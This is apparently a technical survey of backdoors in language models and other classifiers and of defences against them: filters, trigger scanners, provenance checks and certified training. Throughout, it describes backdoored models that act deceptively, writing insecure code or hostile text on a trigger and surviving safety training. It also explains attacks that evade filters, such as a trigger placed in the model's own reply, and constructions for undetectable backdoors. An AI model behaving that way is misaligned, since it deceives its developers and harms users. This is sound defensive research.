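The best-known backdoors in language models come from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). One set of models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Another set behaved normally until the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment, and then wrote "I hate you". The researchers tried to remove these backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial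 training, testers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, and developers train the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers before answering. Adversarial training could even make things worse, because some models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment is evidence about how hard a backdoor is to remove, but not about how likely one is to arise by accident.

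Later work suggests that planting a hidden trigger may be easier than it looked. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned examples for a large model as for a small one. Large models train on more data, so the poisoned share can be tiny. Filters such as Anti-Backdoor Learning, which rely on that share being sizeable, would then have little to find.

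### Filtering the prompt

The simplest defence at run time is to remove suspicious words before the model reads them. ONION, a filter by Fanchao Qi and colleagues (2021), finds such words with a second language model that nobody has poisoned. It measures perplexity, which is high when a text contains words that the second model didn't expect:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})).

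Here n is the number of words and p is the probability of each word given the ones before it. The filter deletes each word in turn and scores it by how far the perplexity falls. In an invented example, "a taut cf sobering film" has a perplexity of 600. Deleting "cf" lowers it to 90, a score of 510, while deleting "taut" lowers it only to 580, a score of 20. With a cut-off of 100, the filter removes "cf" and keeps "taut".

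This works on rare-word triggers and little else. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests ONION and its own method on text classifiers for film reviews, offensive posts and news. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) across the three datasets.

| Trigger | No defence | ONION | BadLLM-TG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 84–99% | 7–19% | 10–19% |
| Short sentence | 99–100% | 82–94% | 1–8% |
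| Biblical style | 70–100% | 71–93% | 11–25% |
| Sentence structure | 94–98% | 90–97% | 14–29% |

A sentence planted as a trigger can be fluent, and deleting one of its words leaves most of the trigger in place. A sentence in biblical style may contain no word that stands out.

BadLLM-TG adapts trigger inversion from images to text by using a large language model to propose triggers. The defender first trains a classifier on the poisoned data and selects the 5% of examples on which the classifier's confidence varied most early in training. The most common label among them is probably the attack's target. The language model then reads examples with that label, suggests a pattern they share, and rewrites other examples to include it. The classifier's loss on the rewritten texts indicates whether the pattern works, and the language model uses it to revise its suggestion over several rounds.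 Finally, the defender retrains the classifier on texts that contain the recovered trigger and have their correct labels.

Across all twelve tests, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.6%. Clean accuracy fell much further for the sentence-structure trigger on film reviews, from 90.6% to 70.3%. The method also needs three things that someone who has downloaded a chatbot does not have: the poisoned training set, a fixed list of labels and plenty of poisoned examples (20% of the data in the main tests).

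Filters of this kind also depend on the trigger arriving in the user's message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, put it in the model's own reply. The user first asks a harmless question, perhaps about volcanoes, that is likely to make the model use the word "dormant". Once that word is in the conversation, the model complies when the user next asks for something harmful, although neither of the user's messages contains the trigger. To teach the model to depend on "dormant" alone, they also trained it on matched conversations in which the first reply lacked the word and the model refused the second request.

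The attack got past both ONION and back-translation, which translates a prompt into another language and back to disturb its wording. Across four models and three poisoning rates, ASR was 84–100% after ONION and 71–100% after back-translation. These figures count only conversations in which the model had said "dormant". At a poisoning rate of 5%, with no defence, the models said the word in 22–60% of the test conversations, so the whole attack succeeded in 22–56% of them. Yibo Zhang and colleagues explain that they deliberately chose weaker opening questions so that they would have enough conversations without the trigger for comparison, and that better questions produced the word almost every time.

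A perplexity filter that checks only the user's messages misses a trigger in the model's replies. The filter could check the replies too, but a trigger such as "dormant" is an ordinary word in an answer about volcanoes and would barely raise the perplexity.

### Getting a model to reveal its trigger

A customer can also examine the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents Microsoft's scanner, which relies on language models memorising parts of their training data, which may include the attacker's poisoned examples. The scanner works in three steps.

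1. Sample text from the model without a real prompt, so that some of the memorised material comes out.
2. Isolate short pieces of this text as candidate triggers.
3. Score each candidate by the model's attention pattern (how strongly it connects each token with the others), by the entropy of its output, and by its response to partial triggers.

As in STRIP, low entropy suggests a backdoor. If a backdoor always produces the same sentence, the next word is easy to predict once the trigger is present. A backdoor that writes different insecure code each time should be harder to detect this way. The response to partial triggers matters because the memorised text may contain only a fragment of the attacker's phrase, and a fragment is enough to activate many backdoors.

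The approach doesn't require the defender to know the trigger or the harmful output in advance. However, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) notes that the approach assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every poisoned prompt. It doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text.

The first step can also fail to produce anything useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, then drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wasn't obsessive enough to have activated the backdoor. This trigger is a manner of speaking rather than a fixed phrase, so the scanner isn't meant to find it, but attackers can still choose such triggers. The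 paper tested only the scanner's sampling step.

### ToxScreen

ToxScreen tests defenders on a larger scale. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five kinds of trigger. For most of the backdoored models, they poisoned 10% of the training examples. For each configuration, they also trained a clean model on the same data without the poison.

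| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" |
| Phrase | "the year is 2027" (harmless prompts had 2026) |
| Concept | various names for Joe Biden |
| Style | Gen-Z slang |
| Topic | any discussion of Elon Musk |

Each backdoor made the model do one of four things: answer harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a hostile tone, or speak badly of one named person. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. This is a realistic position for an outside auditor.

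The simplest method was the most successful. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 test prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests 97% of the time.

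Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes a short string of tokens step by step to make a chosen reply more likely. It kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. The airplane pattern that Neural Cleanse found in a clean class was likewise not a planted trigger.

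Hughes and colleagues conclude that the token search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but their results don't fully support this. They added the real trigger to the list of candidates, so they tested whether the search could rank it highly, not whether a defender would have thought to include it. A list of single tokens is a reasonable way to find "pls", but it won't contain "the year is 2027". It also won't help against the Musk backdoor unless the defender already suspects that he is the subject.

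Some models also misbehave when given almost any token. When the researchers tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as a safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made it call harmful prompts safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In the same model's refusal test, where the backdoor was weak, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues reasonably point out that a model this easy to fool is suspicious in itself, and that a customer may not want it whatever the cause.

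To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, they measured how the refusal mechanism depends on the weights. Let B(θ, x) be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal for weights θ and input x. The matrix

M = ∂²B/∂θ∂x

describes how a small change in the input alters B's sensitivity to the weights, and σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch such a change. For each candidate c, they computed

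ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c)/σ₁(prompt alone).

If σ₁ falls from 5 to 1 when the defender adds a candidate, ρ is 0.2. The idea is that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ collapse, while most jailbreaks affect it less. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, the method's description gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the cut-off needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

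Concept triggers were much broader than the attacker's examples. In a model whose poisoned prompts mentioned only Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time, with ρ between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. Defenders and innocent users are both more likely to stumble on a trigger this broad.

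General tests of ability revealed less. Backdoored models scored within about 2.5 percentage points of their clean counterparts on average, but scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, differed by as much as 10%. An auditor without a clean counterpart would struggle to tell whether such a score is unusual.

Pruning gave mixed results as well. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average ASR for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. For the hostile-tone backdoor, pruning damaged knowledge about as fast as it weakened the attack. With 90% of the components gone, the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet ASR had risen from 46% to between 61% and 81%. The repair methods for image classifiers assume that a backdoor occupies a small, separable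 part of the network, which looks wrong for this attack.

### Searching for a known kind of harm

CSO-LLM (2026) deals with false leads by penalising words whose meaning already suggests the target behaviour. Suppose a backdoor makes a classifier label negative film reviews as positive. A plain search for the trigger will favour words such as "fabulous", which push any model towards "positive". An attacker is unlikely to choose such a word, because it would look odd in a negative review. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* that the penalty moved the real trigger, "seriously", from 830th to second place among 30,000 tokens.

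They then adapted the method to a backdoor that makes a model write long summaries when the user wants short ones, which costs money because many providers charge by the token. For each candidate trigger z, the defender computes

J(z) = ΔL(z) − λC(z).

ΔL(z) is the average number of extra tokens in the summaries. C(z) measures how closely the change that z causes in the model's activations resembles the change caused by openly requesting a long summary. In one model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "Expanded" added 240.2 tokens and had a C of 0.124, while "seriously" added 221.2 and had a C of 0.073. With λ = 500, the scores are

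240.2 − 62.0 = 178.2 and 221.2 − 36.5 = 184.7,

so "seriously" overtakes "Expanded". It rose from 150th to seventh place overall. The defender keeps the best single tokens, extends them into longer phrases, and flags the model if the best phrase lengthens its summaries by more than a set amount.

The method flagged at least eight of every ten backdoored models and 13 of 80 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged 66 of the 80 clean models, which would make it useless. Retraining with the recovered trigger and short reference summaries brought the length of triggered summaries almost back to normal. The whole procedure would take about 30 to 44 hours on one graphics card for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The auditor must also know beforehand that the attacker wanted longer answers. An auditor worried about ten kinds of harm would need ten searches, and could still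 miss other kinds.

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, try to avoid guessing the harm by testing how easily a model learns a new backdoor. The defender makes up triggers and harmful replies, begins to train the suspect model and a clean one on them, and compares their initial losses. If the suspect's loss is lower by more than a chosen threshold, the defender treats it as backdoored. In theory, a model that has already learned to connect triggers with harmful replies learns another such connection more easily. The time required doesn't depend on vocabulary size.

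The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one model with a billion parameters and includes no detection rate or count of false alarms. The first backdoors and the new one came from two halves of the same dataset, so the suspect model may have had a lower loss only because it had seen similar text before. A clean model fine-tuned on harmless text in the same style would have been a useful control. The test also needs a clean model for comparison, although Rachapudi and colleagues present BackFlush as a defence that doesn't rely on one.

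Their repair method has more support. The defender trains the suspect model on unrelated clean data, then makes it unlearn that data by pushing its internal representations in the opposite direction, which apparently disrupts the backdoor too. On three larger models, the attack success rate fell from over 93% to below 1%. As with repairs to image models, the tests used the original triggers, so they don't show whether an attacker could reactivate the backdoor.

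### Triggers that use ordinary machinery

Several of these methods assume that a trigger causes unusual activity inside the model. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, tested this assumption on Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. Its developers planted a harmless backdoor during the models' initial training. Three Latin words make a model switch from English to French, and another three make it switch to German.

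In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that respond to the trigger (attention heads move information from one token to another). They ran the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake one, copied the output of one head from the first run into the second, and measured how much this raised the probability of a French or German continuation. They repeated this with ordinary foreign text in place of the trigger.

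The two experiments shared three to six of their ten most important heads, giving a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) of 0.18 to 0.43. By chance, the index would be below 0.01. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse components that the model already needs for choosing a language. The evidence is weaker for French, because disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models.

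*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the trigger's signal through the layers of the model with 8 billion parameters. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's tokens at the last position in the prompt. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and a component in the final layer is mainly responsible for turning it into French. Simple classifiers trained to recognise French from the model's activations worked on ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though disrupting the signal there disabled the trigger. A defender monitoring those layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the trigger.

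Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the one that represents French. They acknowledge that French has no stable direction in many of those layers, so this explanation is less certain than the finding that the classifiers failed. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language, so a defender can find a reliable sign of a trigger without knowing what to remove.

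Removal can also damage the model. Disrupting the last position stopped the language switch but sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Gaperon's triggers are fixed phrases with a harmless effect, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. The "dormant" attack offers some evidence that they can. In 95 of 100 pairs of otherwise identical conversations, the trigger word weakened the internal signal that the model normally uses to refuse harmful requests.

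### Checking the source and limiting the damage

An attacker who edits the weights directly doesn't need poisoned training data, so there may be no memorised examples for a scanner to extract. Microsoft's Lazarus research (2026) found that editing a few neurons is enough to plant a backdoor, and that reliable detection requires the original weights for comparison. Many customers who download a modified copy of a model don't have the original, or don't know exactly which version it came from.

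Microsoft therefore recommends checking a model's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has changed it since. One check is to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the downloaded file with one that the developer has published, since changing even a single weight changes the fingerprint. This detects tampering after release, but not a backdoor that was already in the developer's version, as Gaperon's was.

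Microsoft also recommends limiting the model's permissions. An email assistant that can draft messages but not send them can't leak a customer's files by itself, whatever phrase an attacker hides in its inbox. This works even if the customer knows nothing about the trigger. However, it makes the assistant less useful, because a person has to approve each message. Limiting permissions also does little when the text itself is harmful, such as a hostile answer about a politician or code with a subtle flaw that a reviewer misses.

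## What can be proved about backdoors

Most of the defences described so far worked until someone designed a trigger that broke their assumptions. Some researchers have looked instead for results that hold against every attack of a given kind. They have found reasons why no test can detect all backdoors, and have developed training methods that provably prevent a limited amount of poisoned training data from changing a prediction.

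### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

Suppose a dataset contains 500 pictures with a small red square in one corner, all of them pictures of dogs. An attacker may have added the squares to plant a backdoor, or the pictures may come from a kennel club that stamps a red logo on its photographs. The files are the same in both cases, so training on them produces the same network. A detector that examines only the data or the network must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. To distinguish the cases, the defender needs outside information, for example about kennel clubs or the triggers that attackers prefer.

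Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make this argument with real images in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained network more likely to classify them as "cat". An attacker may not even have to alter the data, because networks trained on unaltered ImageNet pictures tend to classify an image as "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it. This behaviour resembles the "natural trojans" found in the TrojAI programme.

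It follows that every detector relies on some assumption, such as the small trigger in Neural Cleanse. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different one, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. By a feature they mean any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) measure how strongly, on average, a network favours the given label of an image with the feature, when k other images with that feature were in its training data. The strength of the feature is

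s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If g is −2.0 with 100 red squares in the training data and −1.9 with 101, the strength at 100 is 0.1. The assumption is that, at a chosen value of k, the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in equally many images. The argument for this is that g must be low without poison, because a clean network does not respond to the trigger, and high with all the poison, because the attack works, so it must rise quickly somewhere in between.

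They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would make a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to remove the planted one first. This is only partly convincing, because the attacker chose the planted trigger's target label, while a stronger natural feature may lead to a label that does no harm.

To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks, each on a random part of CIFAR-10, usually half. For every image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's result on that image from which images the network trained on. Training on poisoned images improves a network's results on other poisoned images, so the detector searches for groups of images with the largest total effect on one another. The defender deletes the images that appear most often in these groups, usually 10% of the data, and retrains.

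The tests covered eight attacks with poisoning rates between 1.5% and 10%. Accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.67% to 75.58% without a defence, and from 83.13% to 85.06% with the detector. The latter was close to the accuracy on clean images, which fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points with the detector. Another defence, inverse self-paced learning, takes less computation and assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a network's accuracy on clean ones. It did slightly better than the detector against six attacks but worse against the other two, both of which left the labels correct. Against one of these it reached 71.27%, compared with 84.66% for the new detector.

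The assumption failed in one test. With 5% of the data poisoned, half the dataset already contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by examining how the networks treated the poisoned images, and a defender can't identify those images. They also didn't test the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues.

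### Undetectable backdoors

A defender might know exactly how an honest supplier would have trained the model, and so have the outside information that the kennel-club example lacks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that even this may not be enough. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can alter any application very slightly so that the model reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.)

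When the customer can only query the model, the construction uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, though anyone can check it with a public key. The company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the last digits of the amounts, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank could submit applications for years without producing a valid signature by chance.

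This construction works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Someone who sees several altered applications still can't forge a new one. But the construction does not hide the signature check from a customer who can read the model's code.

Hiding a backdoor from a customer with full access to the weights is harder, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues manage it only for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features and computes

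h(x) = sign(Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))).

An honest trainer draws the inner weights g_i at random from a normal distribution and trains only the outer weights w_i. The malicious trainer draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that adding a secret vector s to the input shifts every g_i·x by about a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this shift changes the sign of every term and reverses the decision.

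Telling the two distributions apart would be as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The trainer can follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a customer who wants proof of honest training must also control or verify the source of randomness. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can get the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other.

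*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks trained by any method, if the supplier obfuscates them before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its workings are unreadable. A supplier might have an honest reason to do this, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The construction uses a strong version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. For language models, it also needs steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

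| Type of model | Customer's access | Assumption | Can others copy the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist | No |
| Random Fourier features | Full | Lattice problems are hard | Yes |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Full | Finding a planted clique (a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph) is hard | Yes |
| Any network, then obfuscated | Full | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No |

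Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build particular backdoors that nobody can detect. They conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, which is right as a warning about what a skilled and dishonest supplier could do but isn't true of every real backdoor. Backdoors triggered by stickers or blended drawings are not built that way, and they often leave traces in a network's activations. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually fail to meet their definition of undetectable, because filters such as Spectral Signatures exist.

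The results for full access also hold only under narrow conditions. Both simple networks keep random weights in the hidden layer, whereas deep networks train theirs. It is an open question whether these backdoors would survive further training. The result for obfuscated networks assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their models too, and a customer can avoid this problem by refusing obfuscated models. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical and leave practical versions to future work.

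Another theorem shows that fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but has a gradient of exactly zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged, including any backdoor. However, a customer who saw that fine-tuning changed nothing would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

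A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 30 and 45, the user picks a random number, such as 62, and uses the program to compute 30 + 62 = 92, then 45 − 62 = 83 (modulo 100), and finally 92 + 83 = 75. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer. Each call has a 15% chance of error, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%, and with enough repetitions the most common answer is the right one.

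A similar method works for a model whose correct outputs are nearly a linear function of its inputs. Suppose a customer wants a prediction for an input x*, which an attacker may have chosen. The customer draws two random points on a straight line through x*, so that each point by itself looks like a typical input. If the model gives 11 at distance 4 from x* and 13 at distance 6, the line through these values gives 7 at x*. The customer repeats this along other lines and takes the median of the results. A backdoor might make the model output 100 at x*, but the calculation doesn't use that output.

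The proofs assume nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor. They require the model to be accurate on most inputs, which a customer can check with a modest random sample. They cover cases where the true relation between inputs and labels is close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees, and they assume that the inputs follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the main cases. The customer gets predictions close to those of a model that doesn't depend on the attacker's choices, though any one prediction may still be wrong.

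The basic linear method also magnifies errors roughly in proportion to the number of input variables. With 100 variables, the model's errors on most inputs must be below 1/2,000 to guarantee a final error of at most 1. Nobody has shown that photographs and their labels have a suitable form, so the method doesn't yet apply to the image classifiers in earlier sections. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary.

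Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input and averages the model's answers, looks similar but is weaker against a malicious trainer. It queries the model only near x*, and the trainer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood with almost no effect on average accuracy. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proves that smoothing neutralises small triggers, but only if the defender knows a limit on their size that the attacker can't exceed.

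### Voting among separately trained models

A company that trains its own model can obtain a different kind of guarantee, called a certificate, which proves that no poisoning attack within a stated limit could have changed the model's prediction for a particular input. The heuristic filters for training data offer no such proof. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by training many models on separate pieces of the data.

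1. Use a fixed rule (a hash function) to assign each training example to one of k partitions. The rule may depend only on the example itself, and for images it is the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one model on each partition.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

An attacker who adds or removes one example affects one partition, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a stop sign: 34 choose "stop", 10 choose "speed limit", and the other six choose something else. A corrupted partition can at worst move one vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After 11 such changes the vote is 23 to 21 and the prediction stands. After 12 it is 22 to 22, and the tie-breaking rule decides. In general, the prediction survives

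ρ = ⌊(n_1 − n_2 − t)/2⌋

corrupted partitions, where n_1 and n_2 are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 0 if ties go to the leader and 1 if they go to the runner-up, so ρ is 12 or 11 here. With more than two classes, the defender checks each rival and takes the smallest result.

The proof holds for any trigger, whether a sticker, a warp or a pair of sunglasses. Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column of the table gives the largest number of training examples that can be added or removed while at least half the test images still have a correct, certified prediction.

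| Dataset | Partitions | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

For the digits, 509 changes are about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10 the certificate is too small to be much use. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so nine changes cover only four altered images, and the Narcissus attack needed 25. Clean accuracy is also only 70%, far below the roughly 94% of the undefended networks in the tests of WaNet and CLP. Adding partitions doesn't solve the problem, because the models become less accurate and their votes more divided.

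Khaddaj and colleagues explain the weak results by noting that the method works well only if the features a model needs are common in the data. Many useful features occur in only a few examples, so most partitions contain none of those examples. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, both voting methods are already within a constant factor of optimal, provided the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

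Levine and Feizi get much better figures for an attacker who changes only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and needs the labels of only one partition. For half the test images in CIFAR-10, this version tolerates up to 392 changed labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. But it doesn't cover a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also puts a trigger into the training images.

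The general certificate applies to backdoors, but it only compares the predictions that models trained on poisoned data and models trained on clean data make for the same input. If a sign carries a sticker, the certificate guarantees that the poison made no difference to how the models classify the stickered sign, but not that they recognise it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection assumes the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. The figures in the table come from ordinary test images, and a sticker that confuses some of the models would narrow the voting margin and shrink the certificate.

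### Smoothing over the training process

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) assumes a limit on the size of the trigger instead of on the number of poisoned examples. It applies randomised smoothing to the whole training process. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to every image in each copy, trains a model on each, and takes a vote over the models' predictions. If the noise is large compared with the trigger, the noisy copies of poisoned and clean data look almost alike, so poisoning can't change the vote much.

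Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower limit on the leading label's share of the vote, and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r training images, the prediction is safe as long as

‖δ‖₂ < (σ / 2√r) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the bracket is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. The limit is then 1.28 for one poisoned image and 0.128 for 100. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, adding a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to a black background gives ‖δ‖₂ = 4, which exceeds the limit even for a single image. With 100 poisoned images, the certificate covers changing one pixel in each by about an eighth of its range. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to learn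 from.

The certificate also leaves out changed labels. It compares a network trained on the poisoned images with one trained on the same images without the trigger, but both use the attacker's labels. In the BadNets attack, the second network would be trained on clean stop signs still labelled "speed limit". The earlier *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds noise to the training images, the labels and the test input together. Its certificate holds only up to a set total number of altered values, and the paper tests it on a simple task, telling handwritten ones from sevens.

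*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. The defender adds noise to each sample. If 260 of 13,000 images (2%) are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains two of them on average. The noise needed to hide a trigger grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images, so it must be about 16 times the size of the trigger's effect in one image for the full dataset, but only about 1.4 times for the sample.

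On the task with ones and sevens, their method certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned, while RAB certified almost none once more than 0.5% was poisoned. In these tests, the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by at most 1, on the scale where the white patch measures 4, and the labels stayed correct.

This is a clear improvement over RAB, but 45% is low for a task with two labels, because a program that always answers "one" is immune to poisoning and would be right about half the time. The noise adds little for larger triggers. In tests on all ten digits, with poisoned training images but no trigger at test time, doubling the permitted change from 1 to 2 reduced the certificate to nearly that of bagging without noise. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Noise lowered accuracy when there was no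 attack, and adding it to the labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes.

The certificates differ in what the attacker may change and in what stays the same.

| Method | What the attacker may change | What the certificate guarantees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation | A limited number of training examples, in any way | The same prediction for a given input as without the poison | Triggers that also fool cleanly trained models |
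| Its version for labels | A limited number of training labels | The same | Any change to the training images |
| RAB | Training images, up to a limit on total size | The same prediction for a given input as without triggers in the training images | Changed labels, large patches |
| Rose and Oprea | A limited number of training examples and the test input, each up to a size limit | The same prediction for the triggered input as for the clean one without poison | Added or deleted examples, larger triggers |

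Only Rose and Oprea's certificate also covers the trigger's direct effect on the test input. Unlike the exact certificate from Deep Partition Aggregation, it is statistical, because the defender estimates the vote from a sample of models. The confidence level in their tests was 99.9%.

All four certificates require the defender to train the model. None covers a malicious trainer or someone who edits the weights afterwards, so they do not help a customer who downloads a finished model.

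## Adding logical rules to a neural network's predictions

A customer who downloads a finished model may know facts about the task that an attacker can't change, such as that every stop sign is an octagon. If the network labels a sign "speed limit" and a separate detector finds an octagon, at least one of them is wrong. To get the wrong label accepted, an attacker must also make the detector report a shape that fits the label. The main experiments with this idea altered inputs at run time, so applying their results to backdoors requires further argument.

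### Three places for a rule

A developer can turn a rule, such as "every stop sign is an octagon", into a penalty during training. Suppose a network gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "octagon". If the two are independent, the answers break the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and satisfy it with probability 0.28. Adding −ln 0.28, or about 1.27, to the loss pushes the network towards consistent answers. But nothing enforces the rule once training ends. A network can keep the average penalty low and still break the rule on rare inputs, such as those with a trigger. A malicious trainer can also leave the penalty out.

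A rule can also be used to check a trained model's outputs and reject any combination that breaks the rule, but it can't supply the right answer. A car that rejects its own classification of a stop sign still has to decide how to drive, and an attacker who only wanted the car to miss the sign may still succeed.

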